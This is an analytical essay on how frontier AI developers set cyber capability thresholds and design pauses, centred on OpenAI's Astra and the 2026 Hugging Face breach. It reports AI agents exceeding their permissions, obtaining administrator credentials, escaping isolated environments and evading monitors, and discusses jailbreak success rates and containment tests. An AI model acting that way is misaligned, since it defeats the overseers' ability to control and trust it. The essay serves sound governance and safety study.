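Notice matters mainly because it lets someone outside the company check the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. A tripwire should include the duty to give notice instead of leaving it to the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document tied to legal thresholds for computing power, may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness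 Framework, so a model could cross a level in one but not the other.

### What do the frameworks require?

According to METR, company policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards for it. OpenAI and Google have different versions of this idea.

| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google, critical cyber level |
|---|---|---|---|
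| Public release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Safeguards against misuse, with a safety case |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale use | Safeguards required at any scale | No deployment safeguards required |
| Further training | Allowed with High security controls | Halted until the company has specified Critical standards, then allowed with safeguards | Allowed if security is adequate |
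| Protection of the weights | High security controls | Critical security controls | A recommended security level, or a judgement that existing security is adequate |

At the High level, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment.

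Read literally, the halt at the Critical level lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which the company could do by writing a document. A separate provision requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI would still have to put the new standards into practice. But the framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High standard, so OpenAI had to decide what Critical requires when it already had a model that might be Critical.

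Google does not automatically halt work when a model crosses a cyber threshold, but it requires adequate security for further development as well as release. This requirement is met if the model's weights have the recommended level of protection, if Google judges the existing protection adequate (for example because it matches what other developers give similar models), or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Matching other developers is a weak standard if they all protect their weights badly.

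### When are safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI and Google both allow the release of a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, while Google must judge the remaining risk "acceptable".

OpenAI staff first list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the result it has to achieve. They put this into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release.

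OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, but abandoned this method as flawed in 2025. A model that refuses every task on a fixed list scores zero, even though an attacker can reword a request until the model complies.

To show that malicious users can't cause the harm, a developer can argue that the model won't help them, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To rule out harm from misalignment, it can argue that the model can't act autonomously, that it reliably follows its instructions and intended values, that overseers will stop it, or that its environment gives it no way to do damage. A developer can hardly argue that a Critical cyber model can't act autonomously, because the model reached that level by being able to carry out attacks by itself. The developer therefore has to rely on alignment, monitoring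 and isolation. OpenAI acknowledged when it released Astra that the model was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to, which weakened the monitoring argument just as the company needed it more.

Google bases its decision on a safety case. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how frequent and severe related incidents have been, and what other public models can do.

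Under both approaches, "sufficient" can become a second, vaguer threshold. A company can admit that its model is Critical and still release it if it concludes that the safeguards are sufficient. The company then faces commercial pressure to reach that conclusion. OpenAI's framework gives no figures for how well any safeguard must work, and the Frontier Model Forum treats judging which safeguards are sufficient as a separate task from judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

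A developer can make the test more definite by expressing it in the same units as its risk threshold. In the earlier example of criminal groups extorting companies, the threshold was a rise of at most ten percentage points in the success rate of attacks. Suppose a new model would raise the success rate by 25 points for every attempt it helped with. The safeguards are then sufficient if they keep the model from helping with more than 40 percent of attempts, because 40 percent of 25 points is ten points.

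A refusal rate doesn't directly give that percentage. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these cyber requests and Sol refused 59 percent. If an attacker needs only one answer from Astra and tries ten wordings, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the attacker would get help 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰), which is too often.

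If the developer adds a classifier that catches 95 percent of what gets past the refusals, the attacker gets help within ten tries in only 4 percent of cases. But wordings that fool the model may also tend to fool the classifier. If it catches only half of them, the attacker gets help in 35 percent of cases within ten tries and in 58 percent within 20. The two safeguards are then sufficient if the developer closes the account after ten tries, but not if it waits for 20. A report on safeguards should therefore state how many attempts an attacker gets and whether testers attacked all the safeguards together.

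OpenAI may relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also find that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

### Designing a pause

Companies can use "pause" to mean very different things. The two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026 covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for deployment. Other training continued on a smaller scale. A useful rule therefore has to say whether each activity stops, including release, existing customers' access, staff use, training runs and tests.

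Some tests have to continue during the pause, because the developer needs evidence from them to justify ending it. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved its research to more secure environments.

The developer also needs a reliable way to stop the work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before producing more output. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, every request for output fails too.

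CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must still decide to intervene, and that OpenAI has published no independent results on how well the system works. A fast switch is of little use unless someone has the authority to use it and is willing to do so. The rest of the job may also keep running after the model's output stops.

OpenAI has a sensible default for urgent cases. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they haven't proved that there is a danger.

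The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes release decisions and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership can act without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require its approval beforehand. Because missing a real danger usually does more harm than a false alarm, a better arrangement would let any one of several people start a pause but require an independent check to end it.

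A pause should end when the developer has the necessary evidence, not on a preset date. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work not meeting the new requirements would stay stopped for "as long as it takes to get there". But a pause without dates can go on longer than it needs to, so the rule should also schedule reviews.

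### A draft rule

The following rule is for a developer that has already published its risk threshold and its interpretation of the capability threshold. All the figures are invented.

1. The rule applies when the median estimate of a five-member safety panel puts the chance that a model has reached the capability threshold at 5 percent or more. It also applies if the panel gives no estimate within seven days of an alert.
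2. The company stops any release of the model and, within 24 hours, moves the weights to restricted storage. It also stops training the model or using it with tools, except in environments that have passed the containment test in point 6.
3. The panel's chair, the head of safety and the head of security can each start the pause alone.
4. The panel can end the pause by majority vote after an outside reviewer has confirmed the evidence. The chief executive can extend the pause but not shorten it. The board's safety committee can overrule the panel, but must publish its reasons seven days before work resumes.
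5. The company informs the government's AI testing body within 24 hours. Within seven days it publishes the name of the model, the activities it has stopped, the test results and the conditions for resuming. It may show details that would help attackers only to the outside reviewer.
6. An environment passes the containment test if an outside team's AI agents fail to escape from it in 299 attempts out of 299, and the monitors detect at least 95 percent of the violations that the team stages.
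7. Release can go ahead once outside testers estimate that the added risk, with safeguards on, is below the published risk threshold.
8. The whole pause ends if the panel's median estimate falls below 5 percent.
9. The panel reviews the pause every 14 days, and a missed review doesn't end it. After 90 days the board publishes a decision to continue the pause, change the model or abandon it.

The 299 failures in the containment test correspond to the 1 percent bound calculated earlier. The bound applies only to agents like the ones the outside team used, so the company would have to repeat the test for a much stronger model.

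Suppose a model is halfway through training. It writes working exploits for two of 40 hardened products without help, and fails all ten attempts at a complete attack. The company defines "many" products as at least ten, so the model appears to be below the threshold. But its success rate is still rising at the largest token budget, and the five panel members put the chance that it is above the threshold at 2, 3, 6, 8 and 15 percent.

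The median is 6 percent, so the rule applies even though the panel thinks the model is probably below the threshold. With the costs used earlier ($50 million for a needless delay and $1 billion for a miss), the expected cost is $47 million for pausing and $60 million for carrying on.

How much an alert disrupts the company depends on whether its training environment has already passed the containment test. If it has, training continues, and the company loses little because it had nothing ready to release. If it hasn't, training stops until the environment passes. This gives the company a good reason to run the test before an alert.

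The case also shows that the draft could cause repeated pauses. The company reruns the tests with ten times the token budget, and the model breaks only one more product. The median falls to 4 percent, which ends the pause. Two weeks later, a slightly better version raises it to 6 percent and triggers another pause. Repeated pauses would disrupt the work and tempt panel members to bias their estimates downwards. Point 8 should therefore require the median to fall below 3 percent before a pause ends, even though the pause would sometimes last longer than necessary.

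OpenAI faced a similar decision on 7 August 2026, when it announced that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Help Net Security reports that the company paused Astra activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. The draft rule would have had much the same immediate effect, except that an outside team would have decided which environments were secure enough.

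### Staged access or a full halt?

Staged access means giving a dangerous model first to people who will use it to protect systems. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI began relying more on checking who uses its cyber tools and less on restricting what the tools can do. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes the two tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. In August, Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber restrictions, though the model could still refuse some requests. Daybreak Red gave vetted users specialised models for work such as exploit testing.

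The best argument for staged access is that fixing a software flaw protects users from every attacker, including one with a stolen model or a rival company's model. A halt gives up this protection while attackers continue to improve. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings from its Linux work, with proposed patches. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, the search cost $1.2 million. That is about $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws the system exploited. An attacker with a similar model might find the same flaws for a similar price, so it matters a lot whether defenders or attackers search first.

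Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its limits on Astra to block some legitimate work. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use openly available models with the safeguards removed.

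The best argument for a full halt is that vetting users doesn't remove the danger that comes from the model itself. Defenders need a version that refuses fewer requests, has access to tools and works on real software. In tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left its permitted scope in 0.07 percent of runs, a rate that would produce about 70 violations in 100,000 runs. It committed none when given the instructions, but a customer's network may present situations that the tests didn't.

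Vetted accounts can also fall into the wrong hands, and in December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it could not rely on vetted access alone. It has since added other protections. International Business Times Australia reports that requests to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from approved networks, and that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's permissions and limits requests that could severely harm essential services. Even so, the model found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing electrical protection equipment when the security company Dragos tested it in a mock power plant. OpenAI refined the safeguards afterwards.

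The choice between staged access and a full halt should depend on which safeguards are missing. If a developer can contain and monitor its model but can't yet stop the public from misusing it, staged access is better, because vetting users already reduces that danger and a full halt would lose the model's defensive benefits. If the developer can't contain the model, a full halt is better, because even defensive use requires running it. Karnofsky's criterion that the expected damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications, supports the same division.

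A developer can also get part of the defensive benefit without giving anyone else access to the model. It can run the model in an isolated environment to find flaws in open-source software, then send fixes to the maintainers. OpenAI now does some of this work for free. This approach doesn't help secure a company's private software or network configuration, and volunteer maintainers may receive fixes faster than they can check them. But there are no customer accounts to steal, and the work could continue throughout a deployment pause if the environment passes the draft rule's containment test.

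## How did developers act when models reached their cyber thresholds in 2026?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026 and first rated one Critical in September, so outsiders can compare its conduct at both levels with the framework it had already published. Anthropic held back a model in spring 2026, although its policy did not require it to.

### The first High model

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High cyber threshold but expected models to cross it "in the near future". About three months later, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

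The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on short, well-defined tasks but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which suggests it could not automate whole attacks. But OpenAI's definition of High also covers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and Irregular thought the model could ease bottlenecks in that work, particularly for moderately skilled operators.

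A High rating doesn't stop a release if the developer adds safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login details, and used classifiers to send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. It expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. The February case therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to act on a suspicion when it expected little disruption, but it doesn't show what the company would do if a threshold blocked an important release.

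### Mythos Preview and Anthropic's policy

In April Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic attributed the decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities in its system card, whose summary doesn't name a threshold. A participant in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes a more explicit statement from the card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

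The participant was objecting to a pessimistic reading of this statement, that Anthropic's policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. The participant read it more generously, as saying that Anthropic thought the model posed specific threats that a limited release could handle, not the general danger of an AI system that had become too powerful. On either reading, no threshold set in advance required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the company could have changed its mind without breaking its policy.

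The decision looks sensible, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that month that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network. But Anthropic didn't tie the decision to a stated level of ability, so outsiders can't use it to predict whether the company would restrict the next model.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened.

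Axios reports that agents had already gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test the same day, a model from the same family as Astra obtained a new administrator credential. OpenAI says the models took these actions while trying to complete their cyber tests.

Critical is the only level at which the framework requires safeguards at any scale of internal use. OpenAI had rated Sol High, so at least one of the two models at Hugging Face was below that level. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had tools.

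OpenAI later tested its safeguards and concluded that those on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. Testers may have to remove a model's refusals to measure its ability, but they can still watch what it does and stop it.

The models' capability does not fully explain the breach either. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56 percent of the tests. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking. Astra would be more dangerous in a criminal's hands, and a capability threshold correctly reflects that, but Sol was more likely to exceed its permission in these tests.

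Astra's clean record calls for some caution. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Testers partly rely on that reasoning to tell why a model behaved well, so good behaviour in a test becomes harder to interpret.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's tests of Astra in early August showed large advances in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It introduced stricter security rules, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. Internal Astra work that did not yet meet the rules had to stop. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

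*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first frontier AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the announcement. If it had waited for that rating before acting, staff could have kept using Astra under the old security rules for most of August. A rule that applies when a developer can't rule out a level avoids that delay.

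The restrictions did not cover every strong cyber model. On 10 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with fewer restrictions. The framework allowed this because Sol was below the Critical threshold. But Sol, unlike Astra, had taken part in the Hugging Face breach, so a rule based on past incidents might have placed stricter limits on Sol.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue. Its evidence that Astra was safe enough included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also monitored all external use of Astra with tools, and warned customers that its safeguards might interrupt even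 work unrelated to security.

Because of the threshold, many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the model use it covered. It is hard to say how long the threshold delayed the release. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, but Axios had described its planned release date as unclear. If OpenAI had already planned to release it in September, the delay would have been very short.

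OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. Its announcements in August and September describe the new controls in some detail but don't state what test result would have stopped it from releasing Astra. An outsider can confirm that OpenAI did substantial work before the release, but not that the work met a standard fixed in advance.

### Did Irregular's results contradict the Critical rating?

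OpenAI based the rating partly on its expert-led tests, in which Astra wrote working exploit chains for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, which tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI, reported that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

The two findings don't contradict each other. The companies may have meant different things by "hardened", and their tests allowed different tools and amounts of computing power.

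The framework's Critical threshold requires success against "hardened" targets. Irregular's finding would count against the rating if the threshold required success against fully hardened ones. Irregular also found that Astra could consistently discover and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets, and concluded that using Astra offensively could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

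A stronger objection is that the evidence comes from few products. OpenAI's expert-led evidence covers only two, and Irregular's published examples add only a few more. These results show that Astra can do this kind of work but are weaker evidence that it can do so across "many" critical systems.

OpenAI may have further evidence that it hasn't published. Even if it doesn't, the rating was a reasonable precaution, because wrongly calling Astra Critical would mostly have meant some extra security and delay. AISI later judged that Astra's success on its Zero Energy range was consistent with the rating.

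### What did the threshold stop, and what did the incidents stop?

OpenAI halted several kinds of work in 2026. The table separates these halts by cause, since reports often treat them as a single pause.

| When | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face breach | Use of frontier models in research clusters where runs could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Gradually, after reviewing each workload |
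| By mid-August | Mainly the breach | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| 7 August | Finding that Astra might be Critical | Internal Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | As each workload met the rules |
| August | Breach and Astra finding | The largest planned frontier training run | 28 August |
| About 20 September | Another incident | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 1 October |

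The cause of the two-week training pause is disputed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI gave both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down.

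The dates suggest that the breach prompted the pause. On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, while its largest run remained on hold. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its systems. The statement Fortune quotes is about the new safeguards, which OpenAI could have wanted for several reasons, not about when the pause began.

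OpenAI already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. The Astra finding led it to extend monitoring after 7 August to every use of Astra with tools, require its strictest security for the model, and delay the release. By contrast, stops that affected several models at once mostly followed incidents.

These measures slowed frontier work but did not end it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in mid-August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic still saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's because it believed its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require one.

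### The September pause

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It had designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or service would not by itself give a model unauthorised internet access. About three weeks later, a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training of its most capable models.

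This does not prove that the new controls had failed, because in August OpenAI was still moving research to more secure environments, and the model may have been running in an environment that did not yet meet the requirements. But the company found broader weaknesses when it next had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI acknowledged that agents had escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

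OpenAI said its agents had found routes to the internet, but none that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It also reported a flaw that the tests had uncovered in Brotli, a widely used compression tool.

The results suggest that OpenAI restarted frontier training in August before testing its containment thoroughly enough. If its agents could still escape in late September, at least some of its environments were not secure against the models it was developing. A containment test like the one in the draft rule might have exposed these weaknesses before the restart.

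The September pause ended on better evidence, because OpenAI had tried to defeat its own defences and fixed the weaknesses it found. But OpenAI itself ran the tests and judged the fixes adequate, and the press did not report its account until 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. By then, OpenAI had reviewed its models' past activity and, as a result, told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

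### Argon and GPT-6 Cyber

Google's decision to restrict Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret because its statement doesn't establish how it classified the model. Google said it could not rule out Argon approaching a critical level, but a model can approach that level without reaching it.

OpenAI's last major decision of this kind was about GPT-6 Cyber, the version of Astra built for security work. On 5 November it released the model to selected Daybreak Red customers and rated it Critical. NDTV reports that OpenAI had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, only High and planned to give all approved Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks.

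In August, OpenAI had stopped some of its work merely because a model might be Critical. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating and release on the same day. The framework permits this if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI had already developed many of them for Astra. But GPT-6 Cyber is meant to do the kind of work that OpenAI withheld from most Astra users, so its safety depends more on choosing and monitoring customers than on refusing their requests.

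The rating is also less informative about later models. The framework has no cyber level above Critical, so a much stronger successor would get the same rating as Astra. This problem has already appeared with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much faster than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. OpenAI could add a higher level, or require a new safeguards decision whenever a Critical model improves by a stated amount.

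### Did the thresholds give enough warning?

Developers acted to limit misuse by customers. OpenAI introduced safeguards for High models before it had firm evidence that one had reached that level, and it identified Astra as possibly Critical before releasing it. In the six months between the first High model and the Astra finding, OpenAI strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with each new launch, so it already had protections to build on in August.

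The warning came too late to prevent unauthorised actions inside the company, or OpenAI did too little with it. Sol was already rated High when it helped to break into Hugging Face, and a model related to Astra had obtained an administrator credential before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI defined many of its stricter security requirements for research only in the weeks after the breach. It could have begun this work in February, when it first treated a model as High.

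A lower capability threshold for internal work would have helped. Developers could require full monitoring and strong isolation whenever a model that can attack real software, even unreliably, has access to tools. Incidents also need their own rule, because Sol's behaviour was informative whatever its capability level. A developer could commit to stopping similar tests after any unauthorised access to an outside system and resuming them only after it has found and fixed the cause. OpenAI did something close to this in July and September, but the capability levels in its framework did not require it.

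### Who checked?

OpenAI's own staff carried out the assessments behind the Critical rating, and its leadership decided how to respond. Outside tests such as Irregular's can help establish whether a model is dangerous, but not whether the developer's safeguards and internal security are good enough.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine part of that internal security. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses in the monitoring of agents. OpenAI later told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

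The review was useful because it had much more access than an outside tester gets from using a model. But it assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it could not confirm that the safeguards OpenAI added for Astra worked. The Straits Times reported the findings on 22 October, seven weeks after Astra's release.

Outside testers can also make mistakes. OpenAI reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July of an error in a test environment that had given OpenAI's models access to the public internet. One model then broke into a real website, wrongly treating it as part of the exercise. When OpenAI announced the Astra finding nine days later, it also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers running higher-risk evaluations.

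## What could make a pause hold across companies?

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing, and someone else may soon offer the capability it holds back. OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) says the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It gives OpenAI's September pause as an example and says the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

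Rivals change the result of the earlier formula for acting on a suspicion. With a needless delay costing $50 million and a miss $1 billion, the cutoff was about 5 percent. If there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, and attackers would do the same damage with it, the delay prevents an expected loss of only $200 million and the cutoff rises to 20 percent. If customers also leave for the rival, so that a needless delay costs $100 million, the cutoff rises to 33 percent. Two companies that both reason this way may each release a model they would have held back if they had no rival.

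This reasoning applies only to misuse. A criminal can switch to a rival's model, but the rival's release doesn't make a company's own agents less likely to break out of a test environment. Competition is therefore a poor reason to relax isolation and monitoring inside the company.

### Pauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI can lower its safeguard requirements in response to what rivals do, and Google can do the same with its requirements for securing model weights. Under clauses like these, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, but if that rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet this condition. OpenAI must also not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This condition is stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it.

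Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse, and almost any of them could claim to lack a significant lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still rejects a general pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build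 it safely, or how the company would notice if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant developer. Only the first of Amodei's three reasons is about rivals, so he could still oppose such a pause because of the other two.

A company that relies on its lead to pause may be able to do so only once, because one pause can use up most of that lead and leave little for the next dangerous model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives his estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

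Anthropic has nevertheless delayed some work without waiting for its rivals. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He hopes companies will copy one another's responsible practices, partly because talented people prefer employers known for them. Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators is some evidence that this can happen. But letting evaluators in sets a company back less than delaying its next model, so rivals may not copy a pause as readily.

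### How soon do others catch up?

For cyber tripwires, the most important rival may be a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The developer can't withdraw such a model or monitor how people use it, and users can often train its refusals away.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open models with earlier closed ones. It estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

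| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

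The true gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. But AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results, and cautions that they can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make it open-weight by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps of the attack in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, which suggests that Kimi K3 is about five months behind American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts,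 three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model.

The gap looks wider for exploits. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. To estimate how much time a pause would gain, a company therefore needs to know how far behind others are on the specific ability its threshold covers. These results also don't show how long an open model will take to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later.

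Open models can also be much cheaper. By AISI's figures, one full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest, but an attacker with many poorly defended targets to choose from may prefer it. Refusals offered little protection. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI set it, and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

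### Can defenders use a lead of a few months?

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If they fix a flaw in that time, later open models can't exploit it on updated machines. Mythos Preview's partners and OpenAI's Linux project found large numbers of flaws, which suggests that defenders can search a lot of software in a few months.

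But checking and fixing flaws may take longer than finding them. Suppose defenders use a new model to find 1,000 serious flaws almost at once, and the maintainers can check and fix 50 a week. Fixing them all takes 20 weeks. With a lead of seven months, or about 30 weeks, users have ten weeks to install the last fixes before the open model arrives. With a lead of four months, or about 17 weeks, 150 flaws are still unfixed when it arrives.

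Each published fix also helps attackers, because it turns a zero-day into an n-day that they can use against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. A short lead is therefore more useful for browsers and cloud services, which their makers can update quickly, than for industrial or hospital equipment that its owners rarely take out of service.

Defenders also have less of the lead to use if they have to wait for the model. In the example, if a developer with a four-month lead withheld its model from everyone for the first six weeks, maintainers would have 11 weeks left and would fix only 550 of the flaws. A pause wastes less of the lead if vetted defenders can still use the model or if the developer searches for flaws itself.

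If every closed developer stopped improving its models, their lead over open models would shrink by about a month for each month of the pause, provided that open developers kept up their pace. They might not, because some may depend on distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and restricting access to the best models would make this harder. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers have channels for reporting such copying to a government agency.

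### What do existing laws require?

A law can impose the same duty on every company it covers, so a careful company doesn't have to pause alone. Existing laws mostly require companies to write their own rules, and only the European one includes a direct power to stop a release.

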